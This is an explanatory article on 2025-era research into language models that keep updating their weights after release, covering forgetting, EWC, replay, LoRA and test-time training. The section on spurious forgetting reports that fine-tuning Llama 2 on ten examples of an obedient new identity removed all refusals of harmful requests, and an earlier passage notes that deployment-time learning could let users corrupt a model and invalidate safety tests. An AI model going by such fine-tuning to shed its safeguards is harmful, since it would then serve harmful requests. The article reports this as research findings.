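# Technical proposals of 2025 for language models that keep updating their own weights after deployment

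## The objection that models cannot learn on the job, and what a weight update is

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Billions of numbers inside the network, called weights, determine those predictions. Training sets the weights, and after a company releases the model they normally stay fixed, however often a user corrects it. Such a model lacks continual learning, the ability to gain knowledge and skills from a stream of experience without losing earlier ones. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, the researcher Nathan Lambert contrasts continual learning with the usual practice of training a model and then serving it to users with static weights.

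Researchers published several designs in 2025 for language models that change their weights in use. Some of these models take training steps on the document they are reading. Others have parts that learn at different speeds, or store new material in a few slots of a very large table. Other methods turn a conversation into weight changes, or have a model write its own training data. Meanwhile, released models could not do any of this, which had become a prominent argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, is further away than many in the industry think.

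### Patel's essay of June 2025

The best-known version of that argument is an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025). Patel had spent probably more than a hundred hours building small tools out of language models to help produce the show. The tools rewrote automatic transcripts for readability, picked out clips to post and drafted essays with Patel passage by passage. These are short, self-contained language tasks, the kind a language model ought to be best at, and Patel scored the models at five out of ten. The score bothered Patel less than the models' failure to improve on it. A human hire who starts at five gets better, because people build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

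The essay's central example is a child learning the saxophone, who blows, hears how it sounds and adjusts. Patel contrasts this with a method in which each student gets only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Patel argues that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, but that rewriting the instructions is the only way a user can teach a language model.

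Patel considers several ways around this. Models do learn within a session. After Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs of a shared essay, the suggestions for the next one improved, but the improvement was lost when the session closed. A running summary might preserve it. The coding tool Claude Code already compresses long sessions this way, but Patel found that it sometimes undid an optimization they had worked out together because the summary omitted the reason for it. Patel expects summaries to work less well outside programming, where less of the relevant experience is text.

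Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely, does change the weights. But someone has to build an environment for the model to practice in, and Patel's human editors did not need a custom one for each part of their job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this point in the comments. A smarter model might one day set its own exercises from a few words of feedback, but Patel thought that sounded really hard and doubted that it would generalize widely.

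The timeline objection starts from the claim that much of the value of human labour comes from learning on the job. It holds that released models cannot do this, that prompts, notes and summaries do not make up for it, and that there is no obvious way to build it into present models within a few years. Patel was answering, among others, the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who had said on the podcast that they expected white-collar work to be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, since companies could collect data on each task. Patel replied that if progress stalled, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

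Patel named the years at which he would take an even bet on two kinds of AI. The first, in 2028, would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts and emailing for invoices, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The second, in 2032, would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar role. His test case for the second is an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences, the channel and the audience as deeply as a human editor would. He expected progress to be gradual at first, with a broken early version of continual learning on the market well before a good one, and then to jump, because copies of one model could pool what each had learned in a different job.

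These are no longer Patel's latest forecasts. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still pressed the objection, arguing that a humanlike learner would make it pointless for labs to train skills such as web browsing or Excel one at a time. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected superintelligence by 2030, arguing that AI is speeding up AI research. Patel still had the complaint about how models perform on the job, though. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) remarked that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

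### Weights and the gradient step

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences the next. The weights start out random. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, training adjusts them little by little until inputs produce useful outputs, and the weights at any point hold, in effect, everything the model has learned.

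To adjust the weights, the training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program then computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose an editor has changed "utilize" to "use", and the model had given "use" a probability of 0.05. The loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If the probability were 0.08, the loss would be about 2.5.

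Next the program calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. One gradient step moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a slope of 2, a weight of 0.500 becomes 0.498. The same step updates the model's billions of other weights, and "use" becomes a little more likely in that sentence. Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning repeats it on new data, starting from an already trained model.

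A gradient step spreads the editor's preference for "use" across weights that also contribute to French grammar and long division. How those weights interact determines whether the model now prefers "use" in other sentences or only in this one. One correction may therefore teach a model too little, and a thousand corrections may damage an unrelated ability.

### Why the weights stay fixed after release

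The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how present-day models are trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed. The evaluation depends on the freeze, since a safety test describes the weights that the testers examined. The computer scientist Yejin Choi made the same point at Davos in January 2026, as Transformer reports: if a model goes on learning after release, the earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. If a model updated itself on all user feedback, malicious users could also make it racist, and even well-meaning users could gradually erode its original training.

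### What stands in for memory

The software puts earlier text back into the model's input, so people who use these systems may well feel that the model remembers them.

The context window is the text a model can read at once. A model can pick up a pattern from a handful of examples placed there, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated it in 2020. Context windows have since grown much larger, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about two million tokens, or some 25 novels. Saved notes carry text from one session to the next. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* mentions two examples, ChatGPT's record of details about its users and the "auto memory" in which Claude Code takes notes on a user's preferences and feedback. Retrieval, which Meta researchers introduced in 2020, searches an outside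 store of documents and copies the relevant passages into the window, as when a chatbot searches the web.

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. *Learning, Fast and Slow* even calls a model's optimized context "fast" weights and its parameters "slow" weights, but the "fast" weights are still context and are lost when the window is cleared.

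In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel considered whether a big enough context window could hold the whole six months, and his answer rests on how much memory that would take. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token so that later tokens can draw on them. Patel puts this store at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Training the same model packed 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 0.075 bits per token, so the store takes about 35 million times as much memory per token as the weights do. A million tokens of context would fill about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the weights.

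Patel thinks the compression saves space and also strips out detail, leaving general lessons. But gradient steps need many examples, while learning in context needs few, and one person's working week doesn't provide many.

### Adapters and forgetting

Fine-tuning can leave a model's original weights unchanged. One method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes them and trains a small addition called an adapter. Much of a language model consists of large grids of weights. For a grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. It trains only the thin grids, which hold 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% of the original. Their thinness limits the kinds of change the adapter can make. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for amending recipes but would not turn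 the book into a motorcycle repair manual. The thinness also means an adapter takes little storage, and according to tutorial slides from Monash NLP, adapters are easy to roll back or combine.

All further training risks catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. It happens because the loss used to compute each gradient step covers only the new examples, so nothing in the calculation protects old abilities that depend on the same weights. Human memory fades too, but gradually. One common explanation is that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, call forgetting a critical limitation of the way developers now train these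 models. Researchers have proposed many remedies.

Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, said on Patel's podcast in September 2026 that when a developer keeps updating a model in small batches for a single business, a few hundred updates cause catastrophic forgetting. The journalist 张 reports his remarks in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. The problem occurs both with fine-tuning on example texts and with distillation, in which one model learns to match another's outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves general abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

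### How long an update lasts, and whom it serves

An update to a model's weights can be temporary or persistent. In a temporary update, a program may take gradient steps while the model reads a long document, use the altered weights to answer questions about it, and then restore the original weights before the next session. A persistent update remains after the session or document that caused it has ended. Only a persistent update could give Patel the editor he wants, although a temporary one may still be a better way to read a long document.

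Updates also differ in whom they serve. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on real user interactions and can produce a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, every five hours. Its earlier Tab model, which suggests edits as a programmer types, had a shorter cycle. Tab's training method needed on-policy data, meaning examples produced by the same model being trained, so Cursor had to release each new version to users before the next training step could begin. Cursor puts the time for releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data at one and a half to two hours.

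Tab is a commercial product that keeps learning from deployment, and all its users get the same updated model. This works because all their requests train it toward the same objective. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Tab learns from more than 400 million requests a day to predict which edits users will accept. As of June 2026, Patel knew of no model that learned different things for different users in this way. An update for one user has far less data behind it, and it has to be stored separately because a shared set of weights cannot easily satisfy both an editor who wants serial commas and another who removes them.

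### One editor, six months, four questions

One example will help compare the proposals. An assistant prepares interview transcripts for publication, and an editor corrects its work every week for six months. Some corrections are factual, such as the new name of a guest's company. Some are about style, such as cutting filler words but keeping a hesitation when the guest is visibly changing their mind. Others are closer to judgement, such as which two minutes of a three-hour conversation will make a good clip. In the fifth month, the editor reverses a rule from the first. At forty corrections a week, the editor makes about a thousand in total, which is very little data for machine learning but plenty for a new colleague to learn from.

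A user can test whether a model's learning outlasts a session by opening a new one with an empty context window and checking whether the model still follows corrections from the previous week.

The assistant should be able to use what it learned beyond the wording that taught it. A model may reproduce the corrected sentence and still make the same mistake in the next transcript. If the editor explained the rule about hesitations using an economist's interview, the assistant should also be able to apply it to a biologist's and state the rule when a new colleague asks.

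Any account of what the assistant has lost must cover the first month's corrections as well as the abilities it started with, such as translating a quotation or doing a sum. Dropping the rule that the editor reversed does not count as a loss.

In many experiments, a researcher has already chosen the facts to be learned, cleaned them up and marked where one task ends and another begins. An editor's marked-up transcript, by contrast, mixes changes that matter for years with ones that fix a typo. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told the publication Transformer that existing methods still depend on people feeding the model prepackaged data. He said that learning at a human level would require a system to gather its own training data and work out what problem it is trying to solve.

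A plain file of notes already does fairly well on this list. It is still there after the weekend, it leaves the weights unchanged, and the assistant can decide what to write down. But the assistant has trouble applying the notes beyond their exact wording, because they leave out whatever the editor showed by example and nobody put into words.

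## Older continual learning methods and how they fare on large language models

Most methods for reducing catastrophic forgetting predate large language models. *EVAF* (2026) divides the literature into three families of methods: those that penalize changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on, those that mix old training data into the new, and those that give each new task new weights and freeze the rest. The paper describes a system that combines all three.

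### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). A large network can usually do a task equally well with many different settings of its weights. So a setting that suits a new task B probably exists close to the one training has already found for an old task A. EWC searches for it by adding a penalty to the loss for B:

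L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_i is its value at the end of training on A, and λ sets how much A counts relative to B. F_i is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's answers on A depend on that weight. It is estimated by running examples of A through the trained network and averaging the squared slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to the weight. Near a minimum of the loss this equals the second derivative, so a large F_i means A's loss rises steeply when the weight moves. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for the weights that matter more.

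The formula comes from Bayes' rule, with the distribution over the weights after task A serving as the prior for task B. The exact prior is too complicated to compute, so EWC approximates it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on θ*_i and narrower where F_i is larger. This approximation ignores how the weights interact.

Suppose a network has two weights, both at 1.0 after task A, with F_1 = 9 and F_2 = 0.25. Task B's loss is ½(θ_1 − 2)² + ½(θ_2 − 2)², so training on B alone would move both weights to 2.0. With λ = 1, the total loss is lowest where each weight equals (2 + F)/(1 + F), which is 1.1 for the first and 1.8 for the second. The loss on A rises by about 0.125, compared with 4.625 if both weights had moved to 2.0. If the penalty used F = 4 for both weights, they would both end at 1.2, and the network would do worse on both tasks than with the separate values.

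Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same thing in real networks. They trained one on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with its own fixed shuffling of the pixels. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight protected the first task but kept the network from learning the next one properly, while EWC let it remember the first and learn the next. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, counting human-level play as 1 and capping each game's score there, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 without EWC, but the agent learned several games with it. The agent also kept a short-term store of recent play and reserved a few weights for each game, so the setup drew a little on the other two families of methods.

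### Replay and added weights

Replay keeps examples from earlier training and mixes some of them into each new batch. If a share p of the batch is old, the loss becomes (1 − p) times the loss on the new examples plus p times the loss on the old ones, so a gradient step that damages an old ability now raises the loss. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the stored data would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Every replayed example also takes computing time that could have gone to a new one. With replay, the transcript assistant would train again in the sixth month on corrections from the first, including the rule that the editor has since reversed, unless somebody removed it.

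Parameter expansion adds weights for each new task and trains only those. The old weights don't change, so switching off the new ones restores the old behaviour. LLaMA Pro, which Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) mention in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, applies this method to language models. The method makes the model larger with every update. It also needs a way to choose which weights to use for each input, because user requests don't come with task labels.

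### Forgetting in sequential fine-tuning, and model size

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned BLOOMZ, an open language model, on five writing tasks in a row, including simplifying text and writing headlines, without returning to earlier tasks. In the version with 7.1 billion weights, scores fell from 33.1% to 25.6% on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects and from 48.8% to 33.1% on reading comprehension.

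Larger models forgot more, which surprised the researchers, but the comparison provides little evidence about whether size protects a model from forgetting. The average relative loss on the academic questions rose from 9.5% for the smallest version, with 1.1 billion weights, to 18.4% for the largest. Most of these questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and every version ended close to that. The smallest had started at 27.2%, so its score could not fall much further.

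Later work mostly finds that larger models forget less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the original pretraining text, which guessing doesn't affect. Among models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, the smaller ones forgot more. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found the same in models of different sizes trained to an equal pretraining loss.

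Marek and colleagues attribute it to how much spare capacity a model has. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, and a small model trained on a great deal of text is nearly full. After they trained a model of 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same kind trained on 20 tokens per weight had enough capacity for both languages. This is a problem for current practice, because developers who want a model that is cheap to serve may train a small one on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. The capacity argument is plausible for frontier models but untested on them, since most of the models in these experiments had 46 million weights or fewer.

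### How much old data is enough

Replay turns out to be much cheaper for language models than the early objection suggests. Bethune and colleagues, who work at Apple, found that if just 1% of the fine-tuning data came from the pretraining set, forgetting nearly disappeared. They fitted this formula:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

N is the number of weights, D the number of distinct new tokens and p the replayed share. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each subject. Since p multiplies N, replay has the same effect on forgetting as using a bigger model. For scientific papers B is 544, so 1% replay makes a model forget like one about 6 times its size. For a set of mathematics exercises, which look much less like ordinary web text, B is 9,135 and the factor is about 92.

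Bigger updates need a larger share of old data replayed alongside the new. Ibrahim and colleagues continued the pretraining of existing models on hundreds of billions of new tokens. They replayed 5% old data when the new text was English like the old, and 25% when it was German. On average, the updated models matched ones retrained from scratch on everything, using a fraction of the computation. The English result held for a model with 10 billion weights, but they tested German only on a model with 405 million. They also report that DeepSeek replayed 30% old data when it trained a DeepSeek-V2 checkpoint on 6 trillion more tokens to improve its programming.

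Someone without access to a model's pretraining data can have the model generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. They then taught it Verilog, a language for designing chips, while penalizing any change in its next-token probabilities on those passages. Its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell. Replaying another model's pretraining data with ordinary next-token training was worse than no replay, possibly because the model then had to learn a second new kind of text.

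### LoRA learns less and forgets less

LoRA adapters can change a model only in limited ways, so one would expect them to limit forgetting too. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems, and the best LoRA model solved 22.4%. To measure forgetting, the paper used tests of common sense and school science, on which the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% and the LoRA model 61.7%.

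The title fits the other experiments less well. When trained on about 100,000 programming questions and answers instead of raw code, a high-rank LoRA adapter (one with wider thin grids) learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. On raw mathematical text, the highest-rank adapter learned much less than full fine-tuning and forgot about as much. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA may offer the better balance of learning and retention for code, and full fine-tuning for mathematics, and that changing the rank adjusts this balance. Full fine-tuning made changes with a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter, which may be why the adapters learned less.

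Other results depend on the settings. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, but can forget more at high learning rates. In one of Marek and colleagues' tests, on a model with 205 million weights, LoRA learned less and forgot more.

The test most like the editor's corrections had the least encouraging results. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion weights a thousand trivia facts, one after another. Full fine-tuning cut its score on a separate set of questions by 89%. LoRA cut it by 71%, which is a smaller loss but still too large for the model to be of much use to an editor.

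### The old methods on newer models

Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared the three families in *From Weights to Features*. They trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on eight tasks in sequence, including judging the sentiment of financial news, completing code and simplifying German. For parameter expansion they used O-LoRA, which gives each task its own adapter and keeps it at right angles to the earlier ones to minimise interference. The scores below are averages over the eight tasks, from 0 to 1.

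| Method | Right after learning each task | After all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.564 | 0.379 |
| EWC | 0.584 | 0.524 |
| Replay of 2% of each old task | 0.577 | 0.534 |
| Replay of 10% of each old task | 0.576 | 0.542 |
| O-LoRA | 0.648 | 0.627 |

All the old methods helped here, and the gap between EWC and replay was not much larger than the variation between training runs. But EWC's benefit did not carry over to other settings. On Llama 3.1 8B, which forgot much less to begin with, EWC raised the final score only from 0.556 to 0.564, because the model stayed good at its old tasks but learned the new ones less well. On a series of ten biomedical tasks, Gemma scored slightly lower with EWC than with no protection against forgetting. O-LoRA did better than EWC in all three comparisons.

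Ning and colleagues think EWC is wrong to protect individual weights. In Gemma, the output of a typical neuron contributes to between 500 and 1,350 distinguishable features, depending on the layer, so holding a weight still to protect one feature can block changes that another needs. Their comparison may favor their own method, which protects features instead of weights, though they did tune EWC's strength on separate data. The version of their method that stores no old data scored 0.539 on the eight tasks, only a little above EWC.

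EWC-style penalties on LoRA weights have done better in other studies. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) reports that such a penalty averaged 76.4% on a set of language tasks with T5-large, an older and smaller model, against 75.0% for O-LoRA, so it is not settled which of the two works better. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a similar penalty preserved about 4 percentage points of the model's original abilities, but strengthening it slowed or reduced new learning.

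### Forgetting that can be undone

A low score after training does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a small model on invented biographies and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps.

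Zheng and colleagues next retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to about 96%, which practice on other people's birthdays could not have achieved if the facts had been erased. They conclude that the model still had the knowledge but had lost task alignment, their term for the ability to apply knowledge to this kind of question. Safety training showed the same pattern. Training Llama 2 on ten examples of a model adopting an obedient new identity cut its refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%.

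The older methods varied in how well they prevented this. Plain training scored 11% on the old questions, and EWC scored 13%. Freezing the model's bottom layers gave 44%, and replaying 20% of the real old data gave 77%. Replaying questions and answers that the model had generated gave only 19%, because many were invented or garbled. This is compatible with Marek and colleagues' success with generated text, because they aimed to keep general behaviour steady, which does not require every sampled fact to be right.

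Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that recall of old facts collapsed when training on new ones began, partly recovered even though the old facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. In their explanation, questions of the same form, such as those about a person's home town, produce similar activity inside the network, so the first gradient steps shift the activity for all of them towards the new answers. This shift hides the old facts but preserves the differences between them. As the model learns the new facts individually, the shared shift starts to interfere, and further training reverses it, which allows the partial recovery. The slow decline afterwards is a real loss, caused by small, separate changes to each old fact.

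The pattern also appeared in OLMo 2 1B, an open model pretrained on real text, but whether the old facts came back depended on the new ones. They came back when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and home towns, but stayed hidden when the new facts were about real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer, because the shared push remained useful. Palit and colleagues could still restore most of the hidden facts by subtracting a single direction from the update to each weight matrix, though the model also lost some of the new facts. They tested only one pretrained model. An editor's corrections have much in common with one another, so they are probably more like the product facts than the facts about invented people.

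### What changes with large models in use

The early experiments assumed that the researcher had the old data and knew when one task ended. Neither assumption is safe for a large language model. Its pretraining data is enormous and often secret. Lin and colleagues argue that replay scales badly even for a developer that owns the data, because the amount of data to replay grows as the model gains experience. Models also go through several rounds of training, for general knowledge, for following instructions and for safe behaviour, and a replay mix that preserves what the model learned in one round may neglect what it learned in another.

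EWC still needs old data, because estimating the Fisher information requires examples of what it is meant to protect. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* used substitute datasets for this, and broader ones gave more protection. EWC also takes up storage. It kept 6.5 gigabytes per task in Ning and colleagues' setup, though Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that the penalties for successive tasks can be summed into a single penalty.

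EWC computes its penalty when a task ends, and expansion adds weights when a new one begins, but an editor's mixed corrections don't mark where one task ends and another begins. Replay suffers less because its buffer can hold a sample of everything so far. The Atari agent inferred which game it was playing. *EVAF* uses a gate to detect when something is worth storing, which typically happens on 3 to 8 of 210 conversation turns. But it replaces the Fisher term with a penalty that pulls all weights back equally, and that kind of penalty did badly on the shuffled digits.

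### Loss of plasticity

Besides forgetting, a network can lose the ability to learn new things. After a long series of tasks, it may learn less from further training than a fresh network would. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues named this problem in the title of their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. An assistant with this problem might remember every rule from its first month but need many more repetitions to learn a new one in its sixth.

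Preventing forgetting does not fix a model's difficulty in learning new material and can make it worse. A strong penalty keeps weights from changing when a new task needs them to change, as happened with EWC on Llama, and Marek and colleagues cite evidence that too much replay limits new learning. Sometimes a model learns poorly simply because its learning rate is too low. Many open models finish pretraining at a very low rate, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that they adapt well to new data once the trainer raises it again.

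Few of the experiments on language models could have detected a gradual loss of plasticity. Marek and colleagues mostly trained on a single new task, and they note that plasticity loss might become a problem over longer sequences. Ning and colleagues measured how well a model initially learned each task, but they report the average over eight or ten tasks, which would hide a decline from the first to the last.

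## Test-time training: changing weights while reading the input

In test-time training, a model takes gradient steps on the input it is processing. These updates are normally temporary, so forgetting is less of a risk than in sequential fine-tuning.

Researchers use the name "test-time training" for two techniques. One briefly fine-tunes a model on the worked examples that come with a single task. The other compresses a long text into the model's weights as the model reads it.

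### A short fine-tune for each puzzle

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on individual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and must get every cell right.

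A few pairs are too little to train on, so the program makes practice puzzles from them. With four pairs, it makes four puzzles, each using a different pair as the question and the other three as examples. Reordering the examples, rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping colours raises the number to as many as 250. The program trains a LoRA adapter on these, uses it to answer the real puzzle, and starts a new adapter for the next real puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues chose the transformations by hand, whereas the later method SEAL has the model choose them.

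On a sample of 80 puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion weights from 5% to 29%. Without the rotated and recoloured copies, the model solved 55% fewer puzzles. A model with 8 billion weights improved from 18.3% to 47.1% on the full public set, although part of that gain came from voting among its answers to several transformed versions of each puzzle. Combined with another team's model and a system that writes programs, the method reached 61.9%, close to the human average of 60.2%. OpenAI's o3 later scored 82.8% on the same puzzles. The whole test-time training procedure took about seven minutes per puzzle on one A100 graphics chip.

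One side experiment bears on whether such updates are worth keeping. When all the ARC puzzles shared a single adapter instead of each having its own, the model solved 24% fewer of them. The puzzles look alike but follow different rules, so training on one probably interfered with another. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks in ordinary language, a shared adapter did better than separate ones. The instructions there distinguish the tasks, and practice at ordering five objects also helps with ordering three.

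### Compressing a long text into weights

Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on stored results for every earlier token, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Recurrent networks instead keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. Their computation per token stays constant, but they make poorer use of long texts.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, keep the summary in the model's own weights. Their method, TTT-E2E, relies on the fact that a text supplies its own training examples: the model predicts each token and then reads the real one. After every batch of b tokens, it takes one gradient step:

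W_i = W_(i−1) − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓ_t(W_(i−1))

W_i is the adjustable weights after batch i, η is the learning rate, and ℓ_t is the loss on token t. The sum runs over the b tokens in the batch. The update is the gradient step of ordinary pretraining, applied to a document the user has just supplied.

Taking such steps with an ordinary pretrained model is an old idea called dynamic evaluation. Its weakness is that pretraining minimizes the loss of the weights as they stand, ℓ_t(W_0), and does nothing to make W_0 a good place to start learning from. TTT-E2E minimizes a different quantity:

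L(W_0) = average over all tokens of ℓ_t(W_(i−1))

Here W_(i−1) denotes the weights after W_0 has been updated on the earlier batches of the same text. For each training text, an inner loop steps through the text and updates the weights, as it would at test time. An outer loop then adjusts W_0 to reduce the losses along the way. This is meta-learning, training a model so that its later learning steps work well.

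A model with a single weight W shows how different the two starting points can be. Suppose its loss is 4W² on legal texts and (W − 3)² on recipes. Ordinary training minimizes the sum, which gives W = 0.6. But one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 removes 80% of the distance to the best value on a legal text and only 20% on a recipe. The best start for a model that will take this step is therefore W = 2.4, which is closer to the best value for recipes. Starting from 2.4 instead of 0.6 raises the total loss before the step from 7.2 to 23.4 but lowers the total loss after it from 3.74 to 1.15.

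Tandon and colleagues compared dynamic evaluation with TTT-E2E in a toy model with two blocks and no attention, which takes only the current token as input. Dynamic evaluation barely improved the model, while TTT-E2E brought it close to one with full attention. The toy model may understate the benefit of dynamic evaluation. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested the method on current open models without any special training. On a set of books, Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 with a 2,000-token window and 3.091 with a 32,000-token window. Adding gradient steps with the shorter window lowered the loss to 2.922. Models with recurrent layers improved by less than 1%, probably because those layers were already adapting to the document.

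### 128 updates in one document

The longest texts in the TTT-E2E experiments had 128K tokens, where K means 1,024. The model updates its weights after each batch of 1K tokens, so a text of this length takes 128 updates. The weights don't change within a batch, so without attention the model would have no memory of up to 1K of the most recent tokens. TTT-E2E therefore uses sliding-window attention, which gives each token access to the last 8K. The window has to be at least as long as a batch, so that the weights are updated on a passage before it leaves the window. By the end of the document, 120K tokens lie outside the window, and the model depends on its updated weights for them.

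A Transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network that holds much of what the model learned in pretraining. TTT-E2E updates only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. Updating the attention layers as well made the outer loop unstable. The number of updated blocks determines how much of a text the weights can hold. A model with 24 blocks could not keep up with full attention as texts grew longer when only one or three blocks were updated. It kept up with six, and updating twelve brought no further improvement.

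The updates could also overwrite knowledge already stored in the model's weights. Tandon and colleagues therefore give each updated block a second MLP that stays fixed during reading. They make all the MLPs in the network narrower so that the total number of weights is the same as in the comparison models.

### Loss and speed

The largest models in the paper had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues then adapted them to longer texts and measured their loss on books. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention, by about the same margin at every length from 8K to 128K tokens. Two well-known recurrent designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind as the texts grew longer. TTT-E2E also processed a 128K text 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an H100 chip.

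Most of TTT-E2E's lead over full attention comes from the early part of the text, and it is already there in the first 1K tokens, before any update, so it is little evidence of how much the model learned from the book. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the lead arises because a fixed set of weights has to suit everything that might follow, while TTT-E2E's starting weights need to suit only the current batch. Better evidence that the updates help comes from late in the text, where TTT-E2E roughly matches full attention even though its window covers only 8K tokens. A sliding-window model without updates had the worst loss of all at 128K.

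The result is less certain to hold for much larger models. The lead over full attention shrank as models grew to about 760 million weights, then nearly levelled off. Tandon and colleagues expect the remaining decline to disappear at larger sizes, but they did not train a model above 3 billion weights.

### Why it cannot find the needle

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the experimenter hides a short string in a long, unrelated text and asks the model to repeat it. The simplest version hides a passkey. TTT-E2E failed it badly once the text outgrew the window:

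| Text length | Full attention | Sliding window without updates | TTT-E2E | Share of the text inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 16K | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 50% |
| 32K | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 25% |
| 64K | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 12.5% |
| 128K | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 6.25% |

TTT-E2E's scores closely track the last column, as would be expected if the model found the passkey only when attention could still reach it and the weight updates contributed nothing.

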